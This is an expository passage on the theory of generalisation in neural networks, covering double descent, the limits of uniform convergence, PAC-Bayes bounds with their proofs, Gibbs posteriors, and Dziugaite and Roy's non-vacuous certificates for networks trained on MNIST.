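Inception and the larger fully connected network (the first and third rows of the table) have about the same number of weights and the same training error, but Inception classifies 86% of new images correctly and the fully connected network only 52%. Parameter count therefore gives no reason to prefer Inception.

The experiment leaves room for a structure of nested classes inside the architecture. SRM penalises a network according to the smallest class that contains it, and a network fitted to true labels might lie in a smaller class than one fitted to random labels, for instance one with a lower cap on the norm. The results with explicit regularisation don't clearly show such a difference. With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels on CIFAR10, and only AlexNet failed to. Switching off both weight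 decay and random cropping reduced Inception's test accuracy on true labels only from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet the drop was larger, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but chance accuracy there is 0.1%. Regularisation helps these networks, but most of their accuracy doesn't depend on it.

### Double descent

The trade-off between approximation error and estimation error suggests that test error follows a U-shaped curve, first falling and then rising as capacity grows. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured capacity by the number of parameters and extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the capacity at which a model can first fit the training data perfectly. Test error peaked at the threshold and then fell again, often below the lowest point of the U, a shape they called double descent.

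Their clearest case is a network with one hidden layer whose first set of weights is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. This is linear regression on N random features. When many solutions fit the data equally well, they took the one with the smallest norm. On 10,000 MNIST digits, the model with N = 10,000 features was useless as a classifier. Error then fell steadily as they added features and was lowest in the limit of infinitely many. The error of an ordinary network with one trained hidden layer followed a similar curve. With 4,000 digits and ten output units, its threshold was near 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units.

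Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that a larger class may contain a smoother model that also fits the data. Suppose there is one training example, with a target output of 1 and a single feature whose value is 0.1. The weight must be 10, so a change of 0.1 in the feature shifts the output by 1. If a second feature with the value 1 is added, the smallest weights that fit are about 0.1 and 0.99, and the same change in the first feature shifts the output by only about 0.01. In Belkin and colleagues' example with ten data points on a line, the norm of the fitted solution was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000.

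Small norm is not a complete explanation, however. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST with a kernel method that returns the solution of smallest norm. The solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they transformed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. The two norms belong to different feature spaces, so comparing them is not quite fair, but choosing the representation with the smaller norm would have given the higher test error.

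### Two complexities on one axis

Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, reply that the VC bound accounts for the whole curve if one puts in the right capacity. Their model is again a linear classifier on N features, for which the margin limit on the VC dimension, familiar from support vector machines, takes the form

d ≤ min(‖w‖², N) + 1

where w contains the output weights. With few features, N sets the limit, and adding features raises capacity while reducing training error. With many features, training error is zero and the norm sets the limit, which falls as N grows. On this view the curve joins two SRM structures, one ordered by size and one by norm, and nothing about the descent past the threshold contradicts the theory.

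They tested this on 800 images of the digits 5 and 8, using Vapnik's low-error bound with the constants 3 and 1 instead of the worst-case 4 and 2. For zero training error it becomes

true error ≤ (3d/m)·(ln(m/d) + 1)

For a trained network with 2,000 hidden units, the squared norm of the output weights was 2.3. Using that value as d gives 5.9%, while the test error was 3.1%. The paper's bound also rose and fell with the test error on several other data sets.

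Lee and Cherkassky overstate their case when they conclude that classical VC theory fully explains double descent. The constants matter least, since the worst-case values would raise 5.9% only to about 8.7%. The value of d is a bigger problem because their limit on it assumes that every input lies within a distance of 1 from the origin. They rescaled each feature to between −1 and 1 to meet this assumption, but an input with 2,000 such features can be up to √2000, about 45, from the origin. The limit on d grows with the square of that distance, so it could be as much as 2,000 times larger. They also took the norm from the trained model, which brings back the flaw Burges found in the SRM argument for support vector machines. Their results support the norm as a guide to the shape of the curve but don't provide a guarantee.

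They caution that they can apply the bound only in restricted settings when training adjusts all of a network's weights. When they corrupted the labels of the digits, the error past the threshold stayed above the lowest error before it.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, question the use of parameter count as the horizontal axis. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression, and found that in each case the way of adding parameters changes along the axis. For trees, the parameter count first grows by adding leaves to a single tree. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so beyond that point the count grows by averaging more trees. When they varied only the number of leaves, error followed a U or fell and levelled off. Adding only trees reduced error throughout. By switching from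 leaves to trees at other points, they could move the peak or remove it.

The same switch occurs, less visibly, in linear regression. When there are more features than the m examples, the smallest-norm solution is equivalent to an ordinary regression on m directions that depend only on the inputs. Adding features improves those directions, but the regression still fits only m coefficients.

To put everything on one scale, they count effective parameters. Each method they studied predicts by a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights s₁, ..., s_m that depend on the new input. The count is

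effective parameters = m × (average over new inputs of Σ sᵢ²)

With 10,000 examples, averaging the five nearest neighbours gives each neighbour a weight of 1/5 and has 2,000 effective parameters. A tree that copies a single training label has 10,000, while an average of 100 such trees, each copying a different label, has 100. Past the threshold, the effective parameter count no longer rises, and error plotted against it follows the classical U shape.

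This resolves the puzzle for the methods Curth and colleagues studied, but it does not supply a penalty for SRM. The count describes a fitted model on new inputs, and they prove no bound that uses it. They also deliberately excluded deep networks.

### Can uniform convergence work at all?

Many researchers responded to the random-label experiments by looking for smaller classes that contain only the networks training reaches, usually defined by norms of the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how bounds based on these classes change with the number of training examples, m. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST using SGD with a batch size of one, and stopped when the network classified 99% of the training examples by a fixed margin. Test error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.43, while two prominent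 norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Sixteen times as much data would cut the error to less than a third and make the bounds more than six times larger. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the problem depends on the training method.

They then asked whether a more careful choice of class could help, and gave an example in which even the best possible class fails. That class contains only models that training produces and that have low true error.

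Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector with ‖u‖² = 1/m for m training inputs. The noise part consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. Its signal weights become 2mu, and its noise weights become the sum of the training inputs' noise parts, each multiplied by its label.

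Take m = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000.

- On a new input, the signal contributes 4y and the noise a random number with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier errs only when the noise exceeds 4 in the wrong direction, about 3 times in 100,000.
- On a training input, that input's own noise is part of the weights and adds about 32y. The output is about 36y, so there are no training errors.
- Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and keep the labels. The output on each is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

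Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed data set is as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound may exclude data sets with total probability up to δ, but it must exclude the same ones for every model. Excluding at least one data set from every reversed pair would take half the total probability, and δ is at most 1/4. So at least one pair remains, and for that pair some model has a true error near zero but an error of 100% on a data set the bound must cover. The gap between the two errors is close to 1, so the bound is vacuous.

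Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. It learned to classify inputs by which of two spheres they lay on, where the spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. The network did this well, and its test error fell roughly like 1/√m. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified the new points, even when there were about 60,000 of them. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points. These distortions hardly affect new inputs, but they prevent uniform convergence.

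Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their result concerns two-sided bounds, which also limit how far training error can exceed true error. SRM needs only a limit on how far true error can exceed training error. The reversed data set makes a good model look bad, so it would never mislead a user into trusting a poor one. Nagarajan and Kolter answer that existing techniques rely on two-sided bounds and are hard to change. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) repeats another of their disclaimers, that uniform convergence may still work when training uses explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

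Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (2020) that uniform convergence can be applied to a stand-in for the learned model. In the linear example, the natural stand-in has the same signal weights and no noise weights. It is the only member of its class, so uniform convergence is trivial, and it disagrees with the learned classifier on about 3 new inputs in 100,000. Adding this disagreement rate to the bound on the stand-in's error bounds the learned classifier's error. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered dropping the noise weights and objected that a bound on the altered classifier doesn't fully explain the original. This answers the objection here because the disagreement rate is easy to calculate. But the calculation requires knowing the distribution, so the method explains why the classifier works without giving a bound that a user could compute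 from the training data.

### A soft preference among models

All these disputes concern which models to put in the class. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that this is the wrong question. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, quote Wilson's recipe: a flexible set of models, a loss that penalises poor fit, and a preference for simpler models among those that fit. The set can be as large as one likes because the preference selects the simpler models within it. Wilson measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model, and holds that neural networks favour models with low Kolmogorov complexity.

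Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that one of the bounds behind this position is essentially SRM. Let every model form a class of its own, with a weight w(h) fixed before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give

penalty(h) = √( [ln(1/w(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / (2m) )

If a model takes b bits to write down in a code fixed in advance, its weight can be 2^(−b), so a longer description means a larger penalty.

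The random-label argument does not defeat this form of SRM, because two networks of the same architecture can now have different penalties, and the ability to fit noise does not by itself raise the penalty. With the 55,000 MNIST images and δ = 0.05, a network with a description of 10,000 bits has a penalty of 25 percentage points. If the labels are instead coin tosses, there are too few short descriptions to cover all the possible labellings. For all but one in a thousand of them, any model that reproduces the labels needs at least 54,990 bits. Its penalty is then at least 59 points, which is a correct but useless bound on a true error of 50%.

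At 32 bits per weight, the smallest network in the first table takes more than 10 million bits to write out, which gives a penalty of over 800 percentage points. A small bound for the networks people train therefore requires a code that describes them in far fewer bits.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the preference for simple models is a substantive assumption, despite its reassuring name. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual model to low error in the way the VC theorem does for the capacity of a class. They accept that some bounds for individual models are tight, but only when the models that fit the data also have short descriptions in the chosen code. This condition might hold because the world is simple, or because people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, but either way the claim that it holds needs its own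 argument.

The objection is sound if the bound is meant as an explanation, but it has less force against the bound itself, which holds for any code fixed in advance. A poor choice of code results in a large penalty. SRM over lines and discs depends on the user's structure in the same way. The weaker part of Wilson's position is the claim about training. Zhang and colleagues proved that SGD started from zero finds the smallest-norm solution in linear models, but a similar result for deep networks, with a measure of simplicity that also yields a useful bound, would be a much larger step.

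### Which claim is refuted?

The VC bound is a theorem, and none of these experiments contradicts it. Its guarantee covers every distribution, and *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that this leaves open how one algorithm behaves on one distribution, which is what matters for a trained network. The experiments do show that the bound cannot be used to explain or rank large networks.

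Test error does not always follow a U-shaped curve as the number of parameters grows, so someone who stops enlarging a network when test error first rises may miss a better one. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that double descent does not make larger models better in every case, and Lee and Cherkassky's results on noisy digits are an example.

A model that fits its training data perfectly can still predict well, which makes the trade-off between fit and complexity harder to judge. If 10% of labels are noise that no model can predict, a network that fits them all has a true error at least 10 points above its training error, however much data it has. A penalty that shrinks to zero as the data grows cannot account for that gap, although the network's predictions may still be close to the best possible. Sterkenburg and colleagues call all bounds whose penalty does not shrink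 to zero vacuous, but a bound of 12% on a problem with 10% noise would be useful.

A trade-off between complexity and fit could still hold if complexity is measured on the trained model instead of its architecture. Curth and colleagues found such a trade-off for trees, boosting and linear regression, but whether one exists for deep networks is an open question. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports exact accounts of double descent in simplified models such as linear regression and random features, but no complete theory. The random-label experiments show that a useful penalty must distinguish between networks with the same architecture.

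## The PAC-Bayes bound as a penalty on distributions over models

SRM over single models gives each model a weight, and the weights must sum to at most 1, so only countably many models can have a positive weight. Neural network parameters are real numbers, so almost every network would get a weight of zero and an infinite penalty. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by penalising a distribution over models instead of a single model.

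### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

The user first fixes a prior, a distribution P over the models, without looking at the data used in the bound. After seeing those data, the user chooses a posterior, another distribution Q over the models. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q doesn't have to come from Bayes' rule and P doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any P chosen this way, and an unsuitable one only makes it looser.

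The randomised predictor draws a fresh model from Q for each new input and returns the label that model predicts. Its true error T is the average true error of models drawn from Q, and its training error t is their average training error.

The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q, P) = average of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) over models h drawn from Q

For continuous distributions, densities replace the probabilities. The divergence is zero if Q equals P, and infinite if Q gives positive probability to models that have zero probability under P. Suppose P gives equal probability to a million models. A posterior spread evenly over a thousand of them has a divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and a posterior concentrated on one model has a divergence of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8.

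For a single network parameter, let P be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let Q be one with mean μ and standard deviation s. Then

KL(Q, P) = μ²/(2σ²) + (s²/σ² − 1)/2 + ln(σ/s)

With σ = 1, μ = 2 and s = 0.1, the divergence is 3.8. Making Q ten times narrower adds about 2.3, however narrow it already is, so the divergence grows without limit as Q narrows to a single value. If the parameters are independent under both distributions, the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for each parameter.

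### The bound

Write kl for the KL divergence between two coins that land on "wrong" with probabilities p and q:

kl(p, q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the m training examples, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(t, T) ≤ K, where K = [ KL(Q, P) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / m

Because the inequality holds for all posteriors at once, the user can choose Q after seeing the data, by any method. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p, q) ≥ 2(q − p)², turns the bound into a more familiar form:

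T ≤ t + √(K/2)

The theorem took several years to reach this form. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) credits the first PAC-Bayes bounds to David McAllester, who began with countable sets of models and then extended the result to general ones. John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced the kl on the left-hand side in 2001. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013, revised from a 2004 note) reduced the logarithmic term to ln(2√m/δ). With m = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and the posterior over a thousand of the million models, the penalty is 13.3 points in McAllester's general bound, 9.2 in Langford and Seeger's version with Pinsker's inequality, and 8.4 in Maurer's.

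Maurer assumed at least eight examples, but *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) points out that direct computation covers the smaller cases too.

### Why it holds

The proof starts with one fixed model h, whose training error is t(h) and true error T(h). Its number of training mistakes follows a binomial distribution. When we average exp(m·kl(t(h), T(h))) over all possible samples, the true error cancels and leaves a sum that depends only on m:

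Σ C(m, k)·(k/m)^k·(1 − k/m)^(m−k), for k from 0 to m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m examples. Maurer shows that this sum lies between √m and 2√m. For m = 1,000 it is about 40, while 2√m is 63.

Next, we write A for the average of exp(m·kl(t(h), T(h))) over models h drawn from the prior P, on a given sample. P does not depend on the sample, so we can average over models and samples in either order, and the mean of A over samples is at most 2√m. This step would fail if the prior depended on the same data.

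Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. So A is at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the only step that can fail, and it does not involve Q, so the bound holds for every posterior Q at once.

The posterior enters through a change of measure. For any function f of the model,

average of f under Q ≤ KL(Q, P) + ln( average of e^f under P )

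To prove this, we subtract the KL divergence from the left-hand side, which gives the average under Q of ln(e^f·P/Q). An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, and the average of e^f·P/Q under Q is at most the average of e^f under P. If we set f = m·kl(t(h), T(h)), the last term becomes ln A, which is at most ln(2√m/δ). Since kl is convex, kl(t, T) is at most the average of kl(t(h), T(h)) under Q, and dividing by m gives the theorem.

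Maurer identifies Markov's inequality as the loosest step and shows that the other steps are fairly tight, so removing the √m would require a different kind of proof. The √m matters little for large samples. With 55,000 examples, ln(2√m) adds about 0.0001 to K.

Other convex functions can replace kl. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) gives the general proof, which follows the same steps. According to Alquier, no choice of function seems to give a smaller bound on average than the kl version, apart from the ln(2√m) term.

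### Solving for the true error

The theorem bounds kl(t, T), and this can be turned into a bound on T. For q above t, kl(t, q) increases with q, so the tightest upper bound this gives on T is the largest q with kl(t, q) ≤ K. No simple formula for this q is known, but trial and error finds it quickly. For example, a network that Dziugaite and Roy trained on MNIST, discussed in the next section, has t = 0.028 and K = 0.094. Trying q = 0.15 gives kl(t, q) = 0.083, which is below K, and q = 0.20 gives 0.134, which is above it. Further trials give an upper bound on T of 0.161.

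Training on the bound is easier with an explicit formula, and several exist. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) compares the common ones and adds two, the refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form and the tighter refined Pinsker form.

| Form | Upper bound on T | Value for t = 0.028, K = 0.094 |
|---|---|---|
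| Exact inversion | largest q with kl(t, q) ≤ K | 0.161 |
| Refined Tolstikhin–Seldin | t + K + √(2tK) | 0.195 |
| Tighter refined Pinsker | t + (1 − t)K + √(2t(1 − t)K + (1 − t)²K²) | 0.235 |
| Quadratic | t + K + √(2tK + K²) | 0.241 |
| Pinsker | t + √(K/2) | 0.245 |
| Tolstikhin–Seldin | t + 2K + √(2tK) | 0.289 |

Setting A = K/2 in Vapnik's low-error bound, t + 2A(1 + √(1 + t/A)), gives exactly the quadratic form. Pinsker's form corresponds to the ordinary guaranteed risk. As before, the quadratic form is tighter exactly when the bound is below 1/4.

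García-Pérez and colleagues also mapped which explicit form is tightest for each combination of t and K, and only three forms appear on the map. The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form is tightest when t and K are both small, and the tighter refined Pinsker form when the training error is large. The ordinary Pinsker form is tightest in the region between them, which is the largest.

The refined Tolstikhin–Seldin form beats Pinsker's when √K + √(2t) is below 1/√2, or about 0.707. For a training error of 0.028, that means K below 0.22. For a training error of 0.25 or more, no K satisfies this. The tighter refined Pinsker form beats the ordinary one when (1 − t) times the bound is below 1/4, which is always true once t exceeds 3/4. Errors that high are plausible, since guessing among ten categories gives 90%.

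Dziugaite and Roy note that Pinsker's inequality is loosest near zero error. With t = 0 and K = 0.01, exact inversion gives a bound of 1.0%, while Pinsker's inequality gives 7.1%. In the middle of the range, Pinsker's inequality is nearly as tight as exact inversion. With t = 0.2 and K = 0.094, it gives 41.7%, compared with an exact 40.3%.

The map helps explain two results that seem to conflict. Alquier singles out a bound by Thiemann and colleagues as the tightest in experiments with neural networks, where the certificate on MNIST was 2.8%. That bound has an adjustable parameter, and at its best setting it equals the quadratic form. But Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, found that the Thiemann bound was looser than exact inversion by about 6.9 points on average, while the Pinsker-type forms were looser by only about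 1.5. Their models judge whether text is safe, and one would expect a gap in this direction when the bounds are mostly above 1/4.

All these forms follow from the same inequality, so a user can compute every one and keep the smallest without dividing δ among them. Whichever form the training used, there is no reason to report anything other than the exact inversion as the final certificate. With t = 0.028, even the exact bound reaches 50% once K is about 0.57, so a KL divergence of more than about half the number of examples is a sign that the certificate will be useless.

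### From class weights to a prior

Suppose there are countably many models and Q puts all its probability on one of them, h. The average in the KL divergence then has a single term:

KL(Q, P) = ln(1/P(h))

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives the resulting bound on a single model from McAllester's theorem. In Maurer's version with Pinsker's inequality, it is

true error of h ≤ training error of h + √( [ ln(1/P(h)) + ln(2√m/δ) ] / (2m) )

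The previous section derived the same penalty for SRM with one model per class, with the class weight w(h) in place of the prior probability P(h) and 1/δ in place of 2√m/δ. For the 10,000-bit network in that section, the penalty is 25.11 points under the SRM bound and 25.12 under the PAC-Bayes bound. The new theorem therefore offers no advantage for certifying a single model from a list.

Spreading Q over several good models can give a tighter bound than choosing the best one. Suppose that one of the million models has a training error of 10%, a thousand have 11%, and the rest have 50%. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, choosing the best model gives a bound of 10 + 10.2 = 20.2%. Spreading Q evenly over the thousand gives 11 + 8.4 = 19.4%, because the penalty falls by 1.8 points while the training error rises by only one.

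Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate has taken one trial shot. The KL divergence measures how selective the choice was. Choosing at random from the archers with the thousand best shots relies less on luck than choosing the archer with the best one. Choosing at random from all the candidates involves no selection, so the divergence is zero.

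SRM with larger classes fits the same scheme. Give each class k a weight w(k) and a prior Pₖ over its own models, and let P pick a class by its weight and then a model from that class's prior. Alquier shows that if the classes do not overlap and Q stays inside class k, then

KL(Q, P) = KL(Q, Pₖ) + ln(1/w(k))

The weight term is the same as in the SRM penalty, and KL(Q, Pₖ) replaces the VC term d(ln(2m/d) + 1). The VC term is the same for every model in the class, while KL(Q, Pₖ) depends on where training ended up. The penalty can therefore distinguish between networks with the same architecture, which the random-label experiments showed was necessary. Q can also cover several classes, in which case the user averages over them instead of selecting one.

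The prior has the same main weakness as a structure. Its probabilities must sum to 1, so a prior that favours some models must give less probability to others, and the theorem does not determine which models to favour.

### What a bound on an average leaves out

The theorem bounds the average true error of models drawn from Q. In *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons*, Bernstein (2023) objects that such a bound guarantees nothing about an individual network. Strictly speaking he is right, because a bound of 16.1% would still hold if 16% of the models drawn from Q were wrong on every input and the rest were perfect. This matters because most users want to deploy one fixed model.

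*Occam's hammer* (Blanchard and Fleuret, 2007) narrows the gap by bounding the true error of the one model that the user draws. Alquier proves a PAC-Bayes bound of this kind, in which ln(Q(h)/P(h)) for the drawn model h replaces the KL divergence. The failure probability covers the random draw of h as well as the sample. In the example with a million models, Q(h)/P(h) is the same for each of the thousand, so the penalty term is 6.9 whichever one the user draws.

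Another option is to let the models vote, weighting each by its probability under Q. In binary classification, if the vote is wrong, then models with at least half of the total probability are wrong, so the vote's true error is at most 2T. A certificate of 16.1% for the randomised predictor thus gives 32.2% for the vote. This factor of 2 is a worst case, and votes usually do better than the average model. In one of García-Pérez and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the randomised predictor misclassified 16.3% of the test images, and combining the predictions of many draws reduced this to 9.3%, though the certificate does not guarantee that improvement.

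### The Gibbs posterior

The posterior that makes the bound smallest has an explicit formula. It is easiest to derive from a linear form of the bound due to Olivier Catoni. For any number λ > 0 fixed before seeing the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

T ≤ t + λ/(8m) + [ KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ) ] / λ

The proof is the one above with Hoeffding's inequality in place of the binomial sum. Only t and KL(Q, P)/λ depend on Q, so the best posterior minimises

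t + KL(Q, P)/λ

The change of measure with f = −λ·t(h) shows that this sum is never smaller than −(1/λ)·ln(average of e^(−λ·t(h)) under P). The two sides are equal when Q is the Gibbs posterior:

Q(h) is proportional to P(h)·e^(−λ·t(h))

Each additional training mistake thus multiplies a model's probability by e^(−λ/m), which is about 0.37 when λ = m. If the training loss were the average negative log-likelihood instead of the error rate, λ = m would give Bayes' rule. The theorem as stated does not cover that loss, because the negative log-likelihood is unbounded.

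The name comes from statistical physics, where 1/λ would be a temperature. At a high temperature, Q stays close to the prior, so the KL divergence is small but the training error is high. At a low temperature, Q concentrates on the models with the fewest training mistakes, and it becomes ERM as the temperature goes to zero. The table shows this for the million models, with m = 1,000. The user lists four values of λ in advance and gives each a failure probability of 0.05/4.

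| λ | Probability of the best model | Probability of the thousand at 11% | Average training error | KL divergence | Bound on T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 48.2% | 0.1 | 93.5% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 11.0% | 6.9 | 23.5% |
| 300 | 2.0% | 98.0% | 11.0% | 6.9 | 18.5% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 10.0% | 13.3 | 24.3% |

At λ = 10, Q puts most of its weight on the 999,000 bad models because there are so many of them. At λ = 1,000, Q is almost the same as ERM, and its higher KL divergence raises the bound more than its lower training error reduces it. The bound is lowest at λ = 300, compared with the 19.8% that ERM would have had.

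Alquier warns that the choice of λ affects a Gibbs posterior's predictions, whereas for an ERM model it affects only the risk bound. If the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it may therefore give a Gibbs posterior that predicts poorly.

The λ in the linear form has to come from a list fixed beforehand, but the kl bound has a version without this restriction. For every λ > 0 at once,

T ≤ [ 1 − exp(−λt/m − K) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/m) ]

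With t = 0.028 and K = 0.094, setting λ = m gives 0.182. The smallest value is 0.161, at λ of about 1.9m, which matches exact inversion. Lamb and colleagues prove that minimising over λ always gives the same number as exact inversion. (Their logarithmic term is slightly smaller, with 2 + √(2m) in place of 2√m.) No union bound is needed, because the bounds for all values of λ follow from the same inequality.

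For a fixed λ, this bound rises with λt + KL(Q, P), which is λ times the sum that the Gibbs posterior minimises. The posterior that minimises the exact bound is therefore also a Gibbs posterior, at a suitable temperature.

A computer can calculate the Gibbs posterior directly for a list of a million models. With a neural network, it would have to sample from a distribution over all possible parameter settings, and good settings may be very rare. Dziugaite and Roy note that predicting with the optimal Q is intractable in all but the simplest cases. The practical alternative is to restrict Q to a manageable family, such as normal distributions with a separate mean and variance for each parameter, and search that family for the distribution with the smallest bound.

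## Training a neural network on the bound itself

If the posterior is a normal distribution with its own mean and variance for each weight, gradient descent can search for the means and variances that minimise the bound. This gives a randomised predictor and a certificate, both obtained from the same training data.

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained networks with four hidden units by minimising the squared error plus the KL divergence between a posterior and a prior over the weights, but they computed no bounds. In 2001 John Langford and Rich Caruana computed bounds for networks with two hidden units. After ordinary training they tested how far each weight could move before the training error rose by about a percentage point, and set the variances of the posterior accordingly. Dziugaite and Roy explain that this does not work for large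 networks because almost any single weight can change a lot without affecting the training error, so testing the weights one at a time reveals little about which matter.

### The 2017 procedure

Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to find all the variances at once. Their procedure has six steps.

1. Start from random weights θ₀ and train the network as usual with SGD.
2. Let Q be a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, with a separate variance for each weight.
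3. Let P be a normal distribution centred on θ₀, with the same variance σ² for every weight.
4. Adjust the means and variances of Q, together with σ², to minimise the loss of the randomised predictor plus the penalty √(K/2).
5. Move σ² to a neighbouring value on a grid fixed in advance.
6. Draw 150,000 networks from Q, average their training errors, and compute the certificate by exact inversion.

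The prior in step 3 is legitimate because θ₀ is random and owes nothing to the training data.

Step 4 can't use the error rate itself, because a tiny change to the weights usually changes no predicted label, so the error rate's gradient is zero almost everywhere. It instead uses a surrogate loss, meaning a smooth stand-in for the error rate. The surrogate here is the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yf))/ln 2, where y is the true label (+1 or −1) and f is the network's output. This loss is at least 1 whenever the network is wrong, so its average is never below the error rate.

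The average loss over all networks in Q has no formula, so at each step the procedure draws one random perturbation, scales it by the standard deviations of Q, adds it to the means, and follows the gradient at the resulting network. This gradient is noisy but correct on average. Dziugaite and Roy ran 200,000 such steps.

Step 6 estimates the training error of Q from a sample of networks, so the estimate needs its own margin for sampling error. If the sampled networks get 2.7% of the training images wrong, the margin is about 0.14 percentage points with 150,000 networks and about two points with 1,000. The bound fails with probability at most 0.025 and the sampling margin with probability at most 0.01, so each certificate holds with probability at least 96.5%.

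### How half a million weights can have a small penalty

The number of weights does not appear in the PAC-Bayes penalty. To see what does, suppose one weight has loss (θ − 3)² and another has loss 0.01(θ − 3)². Both losses are lowest at θ = 3, but the second changes much less as its weight moves away from 3. Each weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we minimise the average loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence.

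The important weight ends up with a mean of 2.86, a variance of 0.048 and a KL divergence of 5.1. The unimportant one ends up with a mean of 0.5, a variance of 0.83 and a KL divergence of 0.13. The penalty pulls each mean towards the prior, as weight decay does, and it also grows as the variance shrinks below the prior's. A weight that doesn't need to be precise can stay close to the prior and add almost nothing to the penalty.

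The smallest KL divergence in Dziugaite and Roy's results is 5,144, for a network with 471,000 weights, or 0.011 per weight. When σ² is chosen to minimise the divergence, the formula for normal distributions reduces to the sum of ln(σ/sᵢ) over the weights, where sᵢ is the posterior standard deviation of weight i. An average of 0.011 means that sᵢ is typically only about 1% below σ, so most weights are nearly as uncertain under Q as under P.

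### The grid is SRM's division of δ

Step 4 tunes the prior variance to the data, which the theorem forbids. The way out, which Dziugaite and Roy took from Langford and Caruana, is to list the possible variances beforehand:

σ² = 0.1·e^(−j/100), for j = 1, 2, 3, ...

Each value of j defines a prior and receives the share 6/(π²j²) of the failure probability. These are the weights that SRM can use for an infinite sequence of classes, with priors in place of classes. The right-hand side of the bound becomes

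K = [ KL(Q, P) + ln(π²j²/6) + ln(m/δ) ] / (m − 1)

which has Langford and Seeger's older logarithmic term in place of Maurer's.

Training starts from a variance of about 0.0025, where j is about 370. That prior gets less than five millionths of δ, but this adds only 12.3 to a KL divergence in the thousands. Neighbouring values on the grid differ by 1%, so rounding σ² to the grid adds at most about 3 more for the network with 471,000 weights. SRM over a few hundred priors therefore barely loosens the bound here, as was the case for SRM over a hundred nested classes.

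### The results on MNIST

The task was again to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 using 55,000 training images. The test errors in the table are for the randomised predictor.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 2.7% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
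| 1 of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 5,977 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 of 600 units | 832,000 | 6,534 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous |

All the certificates for true labels lie between 16.1% and 22.3%. Widening a network's two layers from 300 to 1,200 units increases the number of weights sevenfold but the KL divergence by less than 50%. Dziugaite and Roy believed these certificates were the first non-vacuous bounds computed for trained networks with more weights than examples. The certificates are still around five times the test error, and the randomised predictor errs about twice as often as the ordinary network it started from.

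On random labels the penalty alone is 135.2 percentage points. The bound should be uninformative here, because random labels contain nothing to learn, but a posterior equal to the prior would have given a much lower one, about 52%. Gradient descent started from a network that had memorised the labels, and it removed only some of that memorisation and left the KL divergence huge.

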